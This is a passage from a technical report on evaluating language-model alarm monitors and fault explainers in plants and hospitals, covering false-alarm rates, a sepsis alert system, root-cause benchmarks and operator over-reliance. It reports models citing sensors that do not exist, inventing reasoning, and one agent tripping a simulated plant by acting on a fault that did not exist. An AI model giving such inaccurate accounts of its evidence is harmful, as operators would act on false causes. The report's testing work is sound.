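The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The prompt described the model's job as detecting potential anomalies, listed common anomaly patterns such as sudden spikes, and asked whether there was evidence of any. It didn't list normal events that look similar. Lee and colleagues tried only one wording for each task, so they could not measure its effect.

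A second task in the study gives some indirect evidence. The models had to say which of the three faults was present, either in one answer or through three separate copies that each looked for one fault. With no sample of normal operation, the results were:

| Model | One answer: recall | One answer: accuracy | Separate copies: recall | Separate copies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 69% | 94% | 56% |
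| GPT-4.1-nano | 35% | 67% | 95% | 29% |

Always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time, and always answering "yes" about 29%. The separate copies of GPT-4.1-nano therefore answered "yes" almost every time. Asking a model about one named fault may make it more likely to confirm that fault. Tests of a monitor should include a neutral question, such as which operating mode best explains the readings, as well as the question in the proposal.

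### When examples make false alarms worse

Lee and colleagues tested whether showing a model its past mistakes would correct it. They used 20 days of simulated data in which a filter repeatedly became blocked, with a long fault-free period near the end. After each round of answers, they added the model's predictions and the correct labels to the next prompt.

Accuracy fell in the early rounds. When the faults stopped in the fourth round, most models kept predicting them, and accuracy was close to zero. One setting, GPT-4o with raw readings, gradually returned to 100% accuracy during the quiet period but then missed the final fault. Lee and colleagues suspect that it was copying the recent pattern instead of learning what a blocked filter looks like.

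The same could happen at a real plant that stores confirmed alarms as examples for the model. Engineers have a reason to record each fault, but few people record normal operation, so the examples will make faults look common.

Examples of normal data can also cause false alarms. On the recording of the real satellite fault, a hand-picked example had removed Qwen3's two false alarms. When Liu and colleagues instead had the software look up the most similar stretch of normal data and add it to the prompt, the model raised a false alarm lasting over four minutes. This result shows that testers need to repeat the false-alarm test whenever the source of examples changes, although a single recording doesn't show that looking up examples is generally worse.

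### Studies with fewer false alarms

Further training can greatly reduce false alarms on familiar data. *ChatAD* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which wrongly flagged between 22% and 75% of normal series. Even the model with the 22% rate had an overall accuracy of only 53%. After fine-tuning on dialogues about anomalies, the best model flagged 4.55% of normal series and had an accuracy of 92%.

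However, most of its training examples came from the same collection as the test. On separate data from a smart grid, the fine-tuned models had an F1 of about 67%, close to that of several untuned models. If half of those series were anomalous, flagging every one would give the same score. Even a false-alarm rate of 4.55% would be too high for many uses, since a model that checked one signal every minute would raise about 66 false alarms a day.

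Preparing the data better produced much lower rates. In *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Seo, Son and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of 1,000 readings from which software had removed the regular cycle, such as a daily rise and fall. The false-alarm rate on entirely normal sequences was then 0.20, apparently meaning 0.20%. If a sensor reported once a minute and the model checked each block of 1,000 readings once, this rate would produce about one false alarm a year.

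The researchers then added a summary of which frequencies were strongest in the whole sequence and in short stretches of it. This raised F1 from 67.1% to 73.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, but the false-alarm rate on normal sequences rose from 0.20 to 2.17. On the same schedule, that would be about one false alarm a month. Some plants would accept this to catch more deviations, but readers could not see the trade-off from the F1 scores alone. The result comes from controlled test series, and real equipment is likely to be less regular.

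Confidence thresholds may also reduce false alarms. *Onnes* (2026) describes a monitor, based on Anthropic's Opus, that watched a simulated cooling system for a quantum computer. In one 24-hour run, ordinary noise in the noisiest channels led the monitor to raise eleven false alarms before the fault began. It reported low or medium confidence in these alarms, and a confidence threshold removed them without delaying detection of the fault. A stricter threshold delayed detection by one reading cycle.

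The same monitor raised no false alarms in nine runs when based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that Gemini is better, because there was only one Opus run. The researchers examined the confidence threshold's effect on the same run that had revealed the problem, so their result doesn't show that the threshold would work elsewhere.

### COMPOSER-LLM

The strongest evidence that a language model can reduce false alarms comes from two hospital emergency departments in San Diego. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a language model to COMPOSER, an existing specialist detector for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER calculates an hourly risk score between 0 and 1 from vital signs, laboratory results and other coded data. By itself, it raises an alarm when the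 score reaches 0.6.

The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, has two thresholds:

- Above 0.75, it raises an alarm whatever the language model finds.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model checks the patient's notes first.
- Below 0.5, it raises no alarm.

The model therefore filters only the uncertain cases and cannot suppress the detector's most confident alarms. The lower threshold of 0.5 also includes some patients whom COMPOSER alone would not have flagged.

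The model does not decide whether the patient has sepsis. Software retrieves relevant passages from the notes, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that is now very old, answers yes or no to whether the patient has a particular sign, such as fever, low blood pressure or fluid in the lungs. It answers each question three times, and the software takes the majority answer. A separate calculator then compares sepsis with 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. For each condition D and the signs s₁, s₂ and so on that the model found, it computes:

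probability of D given the signs ∝ P(D) × P(s₁ given D) × P(s₂ given D) × …

P(D) is how common the condition is, and the other terms are how often patients with the condition have each sign. Suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common, and a patient has rapid breathing and fluid in the lungs. If, to use made-up figures, 70% of patients with either condition breathe rapidly, but fluid in the lungs occurs in 80% of heart-failure patients and 10% of sepsis patients, heart failure is eight times as likely as sepsis. The formula simplifies by treating signs as independent within each condition.

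In uncertain cases, the system raises an alarm if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the model also finds mention of a suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

Shashikumar and colleagues first tested the system on past records and then in a silent trial, meaning that it ran on live data but staff did not see its output. The silent trial covered 754 visits in May and June 2024, of which 139 involved sepsis. The published false-alarm rates are per patient-hour. A 20-bed unit has 480 patient-hours a day, so a rate of 0.037 is 17.8 false alarms a day:

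| | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per patient-hour | False alarms a day, 20 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records: COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 | 17.8 |
| Past records: COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 | 4.2 |
| Silent trial: COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 | 16.3 |
| Silent trial: COMPOSER-LLM | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 | 4.1 |

False alarms fell by about three-quarters in both tests, with almost no loss of sensitivity. This agreement matters because notes in a live emergency department are often incomplete.

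The improvement depended on how the researchers used the model. When they asked Mixtral directly whether a patient in the uncertain range had sepsis, sensitivity on past records fell to 34.4% and precision was 35.1%. That version still raised an alarm for every score above 0.75, so COMPOSER with a single threshold of 0.75 could have caught at most about 34.4% of cases. The full system caught 72.1%, so more than half of its correct detections depended on how it handled the uncertain range.

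### How far to trust the sepsis figures

The scoring probably understates the number of false alarms. In the uncertain range, an alarm goes off if sepsis is among the top five conditions. But under the paper's scoring policy, an alarm for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for such a patient, a nurse would receive a false alarm that the published figures leave out. A hospital considering such a system should ask for a recount that includes every alarm staff would see.

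The researchers also compared the full system with an intermediate version that calculated only the likelihood of sepsis, without comparing it with other conditions. The two had the same sensitivity on past records, but the intermediate version produced about ten false alarms a day in a 20-bed unit, compared with 4.2 for the full system. Some of that difference may come from the same counting policy.

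The results also cover only patients whose risk score exceeded 0.5 at least once. They leave out patients with sepsis whose score never exceeded 0.5, so sensitivity among all sepsis patients would be lower. A real unit with some patients who never exceed 0.5 would also have fewer false alarms per bed than the table suggests, with or without the language model, because those patients can't set off an alarm.

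Two doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 of them (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alarm went off. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. This is plausible because a patient with an infection may need treatment even if sepsis never develops. But both doctors co-wrote the study, and a suspected infection is not a confirmed one. In uncertain cases, the system also raises an alarm only if it finds a suspicion of infection in the notes, so the reviewers were partly confirming a condition for the alarm. If a doctor had already written down that suspicion, the alert might have added little.

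The silent trial can't settle this because nobody responded to the alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues call for studies of the effect on patient care. For now, their results support a design in which a language model extracts facts from text, a calculator weighs them, and the strongest alarms skip both steps.

### Testing on normal operation

False-alarm percentages can be hard to interpret without knowing how long the system was monitoring the equipment. Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested a language-model agent on vibration recordings from a Swedish paper mill. The agent compared each day's recordings with similar past ones and read the notes technicians had attached to them. To test for false alarms, the researchers ran it 20 times on recordings made just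 after a repair, when the equipment should have been mostly healthy. Each recording lasted 16 to 18 days.

The agent raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. In the redundant case, it correctly concluded that nothing was wrong but stopped the run early, which the software would have treated as an alarm. The researchers report a false-alarm rate of 5% and call it significantly better than existing systems, in which less than 20% of alarms are informative. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of runs and the second is a share of alarms. The researchers acknowledge that longer runs on healthy equipment would have produced a higher rate.

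Alarms per day are easier to judge. The 20 runs covered roughly 300 days of monitoring and produced one false alarm. If the agent watched all 126 components of the paper machine and performed equally well on each, it would raise a false alarm every two or three days. That may well be acceptable, although a rate based on a single false alarm is very uncertain.

Cable and sensor faults caused the most trouble. The researchers had instructed the agent to wait for clear signs of such faults before raising an alarm, and it suspected several more than it reported. The instruction kept false alarms down, but it could also delay the alarm for a sensor that really had failed, so it needs testing on real sensor faults.

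A full test of normal operation would proceed as follows:

1. Start with the normal recordings from the test for missed deviations, and add others, checked in the same way, until every operating mode appears several times. Do not remove awkward periods. Liu and colleagues cut the start-up phase out of their simulated spacecraft data, which makes sense for studying faults but leaves out a likely source of false alarms.
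2. Include start-ups, shutdowns, load changes, calibration and maintenance. On a ward, include washing, physiotherapy, moving the patient and replacing electrodes.
3. Add random noise to some copies of the recordings, for example at half, one and two times the sensor's usual noise. In other copies, create dropouts by deleting readings, replacing them with zeros or repeating the last value for a few seconds.
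4. Decide in advance what the system should do in each case. It might ignore a two-second gap but report a sensor fault after a minute. A report of a sensor fault would then be correct, while an alarm for low pressure would be false.
5. Run the complete system on its real schedule, with the final prompt and thresholds. If it learns from feedback, first replay several confirmed faults, then a long quiet period, and finally inject a deviation to check that the system still responds.
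6. Count alarms as staff would receive them. If the display merges ten flagged windows into one alarm, count one.
7. Have someone outside the project examine every alarm, without knowing which system raised it. Some may turn out to be real deviations that the first check overlooked.

The results should give a separate rate for each condition, because a test rarely contains the same mix of events as a working plant. Suppose a plant has one start-up, three maintenance jobs and ten sensor dropouts in a typical week, and the test gives these results:

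| Condition | Amount tested | False alarms | Rate | Expected per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 50 days | 20 | 0.4 a day | 2.8 |
| Start-ups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 each | 1.5 |
| Maintenance jobs | 30 | 60 | 2 each | 6.0 |
| Sensor dropouts | 100 | 30 | 0.3 each | 3.0 |

The plant should expect about 13 false alarms a week, or 1.9 a day. A supplier who tested only steady running would have predicted 0.4 a day. Maintenance causes nearly half of the false alarms, so the easiest improvement may be to tell the system when technicians are at work, provided this doesn't hide faults the technicians cause. The engineers can then compare the new total, and the count in the busiest ten minutes, with the alarm budget.

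## Checking the causes the model names and how operators use them

Even a real alarm can lead to the wrong action if the message beside it names the wrong part as the cause. A site that plans to use a model to explain alarms therefore has to test the explanations and then how operators use them.

### Four errors in one pump alarm

Suppose a pump draws cooling water from a tank and sends it to a reactor. The water first passes through a strainer, a coarse filter that keeps debris out of the pump. Debris has blocked the strainer, no sensor measures this directly, and an alarm reports low flow:

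| Reading | Normal | At the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (cubic metres an hour) | 80 | 52 |
| Absolute pressure at the pump inlet (bar) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Absolute pressure at the pump outlet (bar) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Motor current (amperes) | 42 | 34 |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Tank level (metres) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The vibration has risen because the low inlet pressure lets vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse inside the pump. A model could go wrong here in four ways:

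| Explanation | Error | What the operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| "The impeller is worn, so the pump moves less water." | Wrong cause: wear would not lower the inlet pressure | Switch to a standby pump that draws through the same strainer |
| "A bearing is failing. Its temperature has reached 92 °C." | Non-existent reading: the pump has no bearing-temperature sensor | Shut the pump down for repair |
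| "High vibration is reducing the flow." | Correlation presented as a cause: both changes come from the blocked strainer | Check the pump's mountings |
| "The strainer is blocked. The fall in motor current shows that debris is jamming the impeller." | Right cause, invented reasoning: a jammed impeller would draw more current | Clean the strainer, but also take a healthy pump apart |

A test that grades only the named cause would reject the first three explanations and accept the fourth. It also wouldn't show which kind of error occurred, and different kinds need different remedies. Ordinary code can detect that a sensor does not exist, but recognizing that vibration is a symptom here requires knowledge of pumps. An explanation can also contain more than one kind of error, as the bearing explanation does by naming a wrong cause and citing a reading that does not exist.

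A wrong cause is hallucinated only if the readings and records do not support it. If the plant had no pressure sensor at the pump inlet, a worn impeller would be a reasonable guess, even if wrong. Testers should therefore judge each explanation against the information available when the alarm sounded. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for large computer infrastructure, makes the same point about incident reports, which often mix what engineers knew during a failure with what they learned later.

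### Industrial tests with known causes

Several tests use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant in which researchers can switch on faults with known causes. *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 faults, and a statistical detector found 11 of them. For each detected fault, the software gave a language model a description of the plant and the six measurements that contributed most to the alarm. The model picked the three most likely causes from a list of 15. Khan and colleagues accepted some alternative causes as correct when the measurements could not distinguish them from the true cause.

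Their published answers also show how often the right cause came first, and how well a program would have done by giving the same three causes every time:

| | Right cause among the three | Right cause listed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| o1-preview | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Same three causes every time | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The fixed answer in the last row consists of a varying feed composition and a change in cooling-water temperature at the reactor or the condenser. It does as well as GPT-4o because the scoring accepts each of these causes for several faults. GPT-4o also listed the loss of one feed among its three causes for all 11 faults, so its correct answer when that feed failed is little evidence that it diagnosed the fault. Without the list, each model gave a correct or related cause for 8 of the 11 faults.

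The scores cover only the final label, but Khan and colleagues also marked invented reasoning in a few examples. In one, the temperature of a feed was varying, but none of the six measurements showed it directly. o1-preview's explanation cited real readings from all six measurements but wrongly attributed them to a slow decline in the chemical reaction.

Both models are old. Kim's more recent tests on the same simulated plant used seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Without a specialist detector's advice, they chose the correct class out of six 64.7% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. This test also checked only the label.

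Alhazmi (2026) reports higher figures in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, where models adjusted the plant's settings as well as diagnosing its faults. Claude Sonnet 5 named the right cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes and in 33 of 39 episodes overall. However, the model could run up to 12 times in an episode, choosing one of 12 causes each time, and the episode counted as correct if any of those choices was right. Twelve random choices would include the right cause in 65% of episodes, or in 89% if two causes counted as right. Operators may act on the first cause they see, so a supplier should report how often the first answer is right.

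In one failure that Alhazmi reports, Sonnet 5, run with less computation for reasoning, attributed an imbalance in the reactants to a sticking valve. Its changes did not correct the imbalance, and the plant tripped. In another, GLM-5.2 named the right cause, then switched to a fault that did not exist and tripped the plant by responding to it. The scoring rule counts the diagnosis in this episode as correct.

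But a correct diagnosis was not always necessary. A fixed table of rules based on alarm limits kept the plant running in all 15 safety-critical episodes, although it identified the cause in only two. If the right response is the same for every likely cause, operators may gain little from being told which one it is.

*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests background knowledge rather than live diagnosis, using multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which failures in ten kinds of industrial equipment. OpenAI's o1 answered 60.4% correctly, but only 44.2% after the researchers reworded the questions and rearranged the answers. It also chose additional wrong options more often, in 23.6% of cases, up from 11.2%. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a subset of the questions. The test does not check reasoning, but the drop suggests that some right answers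 depended on how the question was presented. A plant could check for this by changing the order of sensors in a prompt and seeing whether the stated cause changes.

### Right answers without the right evidence

Tests on computer failures are larger, and some score the evidence. Microsoft's original benchmark, *OpenRCA* (2025), contains 335 failures from three business systems, with over 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. In January 2025, the best system found the full cause of only 11.3% of the failures. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an agent called RCA-Agent, which writes programs to search the data.

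*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents now outperform agents built for diagnosis on OpenRCA and on another benchmark, RCAEval. The gap is widest on RCAEval, where *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports that a general agent scored 38.0% and RCA-Agent, which was designed for OpenRCA, scored 5.1%. Even so, leading models scored below 50% on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis and IBM that covers failures in systems that run cloud software.

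As *DataTrace* (2026) points out, the original OpenRCA grades only the final cause. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, added a check on the reasoning. They used faults that researchers had deliberately introduced, so they could start from the known cause and trace its effects forward to the symptom. Across 500 cases and 11 models, the average results were:

| What the model got right | Share of cases |
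|---|---|
| The exact set of causes | 20.7% |
| At least one faulty service | 76.0% |
| At least one faulty service, with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |

At least 19% of the answers that named a faulty service therefore lacked a verified explanation of how that service caused the symptom. Grading only the named service would have counted all of these answers as correct.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which an agent named the right component and cause but scored zero on gathering the expected evidence. The agent may have guessed, or it may have taken a valid route that the benchmark doesn't list. Either way, an engineer would have to repeat the investigation before relying on the result.

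*From General Agents to RCA Experts* also describes a case in which an agent presented a correlation as a cause. A telecoms system had slowed down around 02:15, and RCA-Agent named a network-error counter as the cause because it had jumped the most. But this counter was always erratic under heavy load. The true cause was an overloaded processor, whose reading had risen less, from a baseline near zero. Comparing z-scores would probably have made the processor stand out.

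Error rates from computer systems don't transfer directly to a plant or a ward, where sensors are fewer and physical laws limit what can happen. The scoring method does. Testers can introduce faults in a simulator, record the path from each cause to its alarm, and score three parts of every explanation separately:

- whether the cause is right
- what share of the cited readings exist and match the stored data
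- what share of the causal steps are right.

For the pump, the path runs from the blocked strainer to low inlet pressure, then to bubbles, lower flow and more vibration. The explanation about a jammed impeller would get full marks for its cause and the one reading it cites, but none for its causal step.

An engineer or clinician has to grade at least a sample of the causal steps. An existing classification of errors can help them decide what to look for. For example, Taeyoon Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures they observed in 1,675 runs on OpenRCA into 12 types. Software that only compares an explanation's wording with a reference answer is a poor substitute for human grading, because it can hide partly wrong diagnoses, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns.

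### Evidence for and against each cause

The simplest remedy is to make the model give a sensor, a time and a value for every claim, so that ordinary code can compare them with the stored data. The code would reject the pump's bearing temperature. The code also has to check comparisons, because in the false airflow alarm described earlier, the model cited a real reading but wrongly called it higher than the previous maximum.

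A failed search also needs its own label. *Diviner* notes that the lack of a result doesn't show that a symptom was absent if the database request timed out or covered the wrong period. The software should record each request along with its result, so that an engineer can tell "no vibration" from "no vibration data".

*EviRCA* (2026) restricts the model further. Fixed code extracts the evidence, and the model reasons only from that evidence. This gives the model fewer opportunities to invent readings, but the code may leave out the important reading, as happened with the feed temperature in FaultExplainer.

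Citations also do little to stop a model from choosing the wrong cause. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, an October 2026 study of computer failures, found that the agent had already considered the true cause in 84% to 95% of its wrong diagnoses. Its main problem was choosing between candidates, so the study favours tools that look for evidence against a cause. The system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which diagnoses software faults in heavy vehicles, requires each proposed cause to come with at least one piece of evidence against it or a statement that the search found none. In the worn impeller example, the evidence against that cause would be the low inlet pressure.

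Some evidence supports this approach. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps a running record of evidence, rival causes, contradictions and the next checks to make. On 66 real computer incidents, it gave better answers and followed a better process than a matched system without the record. It closed slightly fewer cases, partly because it left more open when the evidence was unclear. In a plant, leaving unclear cases open could be an improvement, provided operators had a safe response to an unexplained alarm.

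The heavy-vehicle system also gives a cause more weight when several copies of the model reach it by different methods. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake about pumps, so testers should check how often they name the same wrong cause.

### Manuals and physical models

Software can also look up relevant passages in manuals and give them to the model. *AXIS* (Dutta, 2025) did this for anomalies in data from the SWaT water-treatment plant, and the explanations scored 42% higher for quality than those from a simple baseline. Most of the gain came from more accurate descriptions of possible attack methods. In the FailureSensorIQ tests, an agent that could consult outside knowledge sources did not improve as much as the researchers had expected.

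The two results are compatible because a manual helps only if it contains the missing information. A pump manual might list both a blocked strainer and a worn impeller under "low flow". The model would then have two real entries to cite and no indication of which one applies.

A physical model can do more to separate them. It predicts how each cause would change the readings, and software compares the predictions with what the sensors show. For the pump, the predictions might be:

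| Cause | Inlet pressure | Outlet pressure | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked strainer | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Worn impeller | Rises slightly | Falls | Falls |
| Outlet valve partly closed | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls |
| Observed | Fell | Fell | Fell |

If the impeller model predicts an inlet pressure of 1.25 bar, with a normal error of about 0.05 bar, the observed 0.4 bar differs from the prediction by 17 times that error. The software can reject the impeller as the cause without the language model's judgement. It can't distinguish the blocked strainer from a partly closed valve in the same inlet pipe, since both would produce the same pattern. The explanation should then be "a restriction in the inlet pipe", with instructions to check both.

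*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) uses a physics-based tool to make the diagnosis and a language model only to explain it. AgentRCA (Wei and Fink, 2026), which Kim describes briefly, instead gives a language model access to a model of normal behaviour so that it can compare possible faults. The first design is easier to check because engineers can test the physics tool separately and then look for unsupported additions in the language model's explanation.

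A bad decision can still pass a simulation that leaves out the real fault. In Alhazmi's tests, the software simulated certain proposed changes six hours ahead and could block any that seemed likely to cause a trip. The simulation did not include the true disturbance, and the software checked each change separately. GLM-5.2 twice tripped the plant through a series of changes that had each passed. Checking the actions therefore does not replace checking the diagnosis, and testers should include faults that the simulator does not represent.

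### Allowing "cause unknown"

A model scored only on how many causes it gets right has every reason to guess. *Diviner* argues for an explicit way to abstain, and the scoring has to reward its use. Suppose a right cause earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong cause loses c points. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering earns p − c × (1 − p) points on average. It should answer only when:

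p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If wrong causes carry no penalty, the model does best by always guessing. If one wrong cause cancels the benefit of three right ones, c is 3 and the model should name a cause only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose they each explain 100 alarms:

| | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Accuracy | Points when c = 3 |
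|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% | 40 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but it would give operators two and a half times as many wrong causes. The test should include alarms whose cause nobody could determine from the available readings. Hiding the pump's inlet pressure is a simple way to create one, and the test can then check whether the model still names a single cause.

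Models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies, so answers given with 75% confidence may be correct less than 75% of the time. Testers should group answers by stated confidence and check what share of each group is correct.

Researchers working on wind-farm alarms earlier proposed converting sentences into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them. Software could then block text that was too close to known bad statements or too far from trusted ones. The early trials used sentences written by ChatGPT-4, so they provide little evidence about real alarms. The method may also treat "inlet pressure has fallen" and "inlet pressure has risen" as similar because they use nearly the same words, even though they point to different faults. Checking each claim against the readings is a better use of the same effort.

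### When operators trust the wrong cause

Some wrong causes will reach operators however good these checks are. Operators over-rely on the model when they accept wrong advice that the evidence or their own judgement should have led them to reject. Naming a cause makes this more likely because it directs attention to the readings that fit it. An operator who reads "worn impeller" may confirm that flow and outlet pressure are low without looking at the inlet.

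Kim summarises several studies of people who receive machine advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially when making decisions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct. These findings are not specific to alarms, but they are a good reason not to assume an explanation will help operators notice a mistake.

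A made-up example shows how an explanation could raise average performance while making errors more dangerous. Suppose the model is right about 80% of alarms, and operators choose the right response to the following shares:

| What operators see | When the model is right | When it is wrong | All alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated cause | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cause alone | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Cause and a persuasive explanation | 96% | 20% | 81% |

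The explanation raises the overall share of correct responses by one percentage point, but halves that share when the model is wrong. If the model's errors are concentrated in rare and severe faults, the explanation may make the plant less safe.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish how often people adopt correct advice from how often they keep to their own correct judgement when the advice is wrong. A site should measure both. To measure the second, testers need to know what each person would have decided without the advice.

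Ratings of trust or usefulness can't replace either measure. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at a network-equipment company to assess model-written reports on two real software-test failures. The practitioners' views on correctness and trust can help a developer improve a report, but they don't show whether engineers would reject a wrong one. Dutta found that explanations drawn from plant documents made users more confident, but the users were his acquaintances. Higher confidence is an improvement only if users become less confident when the explanation is wrong.

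### When operators stop responding

Over-reliance can coexist with alarm fatigue. Staff who have learned to ignore a monitor's sound may still believe the text beside it.

Workload is part of the reason staff become less responsive to alarms. If each check takes three minutes and 4% of alarms are real, staff spend 75 minutes on checks for every real alarm they find. They would spend about five minutes at the 58% precision of COMPOSER-LLM's silent trial. When most checks find nothing, staff reasonably start to delay them or take shortcuts, such as waiting to see whether the alarm clears by itself. They then use the same shortcuts on real alarms, and telling them to be more careful doesn't give them more time for checks.

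A stated cause can become one of these shortcuts. Suppose a model attaches "probable sensor fault" to 1,000 alarms, and 950 of them are sensor faults. Staff will soon learn that the label is usually right. If they then dismiss 90% of those alarms, they will miss 45 of the 50 real deviations. The model is then filtering alarms, even though the site approved it only to explain them.

A site can reduce this risk by forbidding the model to call any safety alarm false, or by requiring an independent check before it does. For a suspected pressure-sensor fault, that check could be a reading from a second pressure sensor. Otherwise, the site should test the explainer as it would an alarm filter and count the real alarms that staff dismiss because of it.

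Explanations can add to fatigue by making false alarms slower to dismiss. A false alarm with no stated cause may take a minute to dismiss, but one with three detailed causes may take five, because the operator has to rule out each of them. In a shift with ten false alarms, the explanations would add 40 minutes of work. The alarm budget should therefore use checking times measured while operators can see the explanations.

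### Testing operators with correct, wrong and missing causes

The operator test compares how the same people respond to alarms that carry a correct cause, a wrong cause or no stated cause. It belongs on a simulator or on recorded patient cases, since nobody should deliberately give staff wrong advice during live operation. With 24 operators, it could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 12 key alarms from real deviations with known causes. An independent expert decides in advance which responses are acceptable and how long operators have.
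2. Collect a wrong cause for each alarm from the model's own mistakes, since these are likely to be more believable than errors a tester makes up. Include all the types of error found in the earlier tests.
3. Divide the operators into three groups of eight. Each operator sees four key alarms with a correct cause, four with a wrong one and four with none. Rotate the conditions so that every alarm appears in all three across the groups.
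4. Add 28 other alarms with correct explanations, including false alarms in the proportion the site expects. Of the 36 causes each operator sees, four are then wrong, or 11%. If a third were wrong, operators would soon become suspicious and the test would underestimate over-reliance. Adjust the mix if the model's real error rate is different.
5. Place some key alarms early in the session and others after a run of false alarms, and vary the order between operators. This shows whether people respond less often or more slowly as false alarms accumulate.
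6. Keep the normal workload, including phone calls and other screens. Tell operators that the model can be wrong, as they would learn in training, but not when.
7. Record each response, the time it took and the readings the operator opened. Afterwards, ask how confident they were and explain which causes were wrong.

This gives 96 decisions in each condition. With a limit of eight minutes, the results might look like this:

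| | Correct cause | No stated cause | Wrong cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right response in time | 88 of 96 (92%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | 43 of 96 (45%) |
| Median time to the right response | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Over the limit |

As in the test for missed deviations, a response that never comes counts as over the limit.

In this example, a correct cause adds 16 right responses and a wrong one removes 29. If w is the share of causes that are wrong, the model improves the average only when 16 × (1 − w) is greater than 29 × w, or when w is below about 36%. Without a specialist detector, the seven models in Kim's tests were wrong about 35% of the time, so their advice would do about as much harm as good.

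Operators can respond well on average and still fail on the most dangerous alarms. The site should therefore decide beforehand how far a wrong cause from the model may reduce correct responses, with a stricter limit for faults that could kill someone. The operator's failure rate is also part of the earlier calculation of how many deviations an alarm layer may miss, so an explainer can use up some of that allowance even if it never suppresses an alarm.

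Records of which readings operators opened help explain the failures. If most operators who accepted "worn impeller" never opened the inlet pressure reading, the display could place that reading next to the stated cause. If they saw it and accepted the cause anyway, they may need better training, or the model may need to withhold its diagnosis.

A second round can test whether explanations help operators reject wrong causes. Half the operators would see only the cause, and the other half would also see cited readings and evidence against it. The site could also try hiding the cause until the operator has recorded a diagnosis. This would protect independent judgement but take time, so the site would have to check that operators can still respond before the limit.

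## Measuring delay, repeatability and behaviour during faults

A site has to measure how long the whole system takes to raise an alarm, because a late alarm can leave operators too little time to act. It also has to check whether identical readings always get the same answer, and what happens to alarms when the model or its data fails.

### Where the time goes

Eight delays can come between the start of a fault and a message on the operator's screen:

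| Delay | Cause |
|---|---|
| Sampling | The next reading may be a full interval away |
| Data window | An average or trend moves only after several abnormal readings |
| Confirmation | A rule waits for more abnormal readings |
| Queueing | The request waits behind earlier ones |
| Model processing | The model reads the prompt and generates an answer |
| Tool calls | Other programs fetch records or run calculations |
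| Retries | The software repeats a failed or rejected request |
| Display | The result travels to the screen |

Engineers can calculate the first three in advance, and the data window is sometimes the longest. If a pressure jumps by a fixed amount and the software monitors its ten-minute average, the average takes five minutes to reflect half the change.

Suppose the process safety time is ten minutes, and people and equipment need six. A sensor reports once a minute, and three abnormal readings in a row confirm the alarm. If the fault starts just after a reading, the third abnormal reading arrives three minutes later. That leaves 60 seconds for everything else, with no safety margin. An agent with a median response time of 94.5 seconds is too slow, because at least half of its answers arrive 34.5 seconds or more late.

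A faster agent might spend 5 seconds in the queue, 20 on model processing, 10 on tool calls and 2 on display. The total is 37 seconds, which leaves time for one 20-second retry but not two.

Taking readings more often can help more than changing the model. With a reading every 20 seconds, three readings take one minute, which leaves three minutes for the agent to respond. Its median response time would fit within that limit, but its slowest responses might not. Readings taken closer together also tend to share the same noise, so engineers would have to repeat the false-alarm test.

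The response time a supplier quotes often covers only the model's processing. Testers can measure the rest by injecting a deviation and recording the time at each stage until the message appears on the screen.

### Slow calls and long queues

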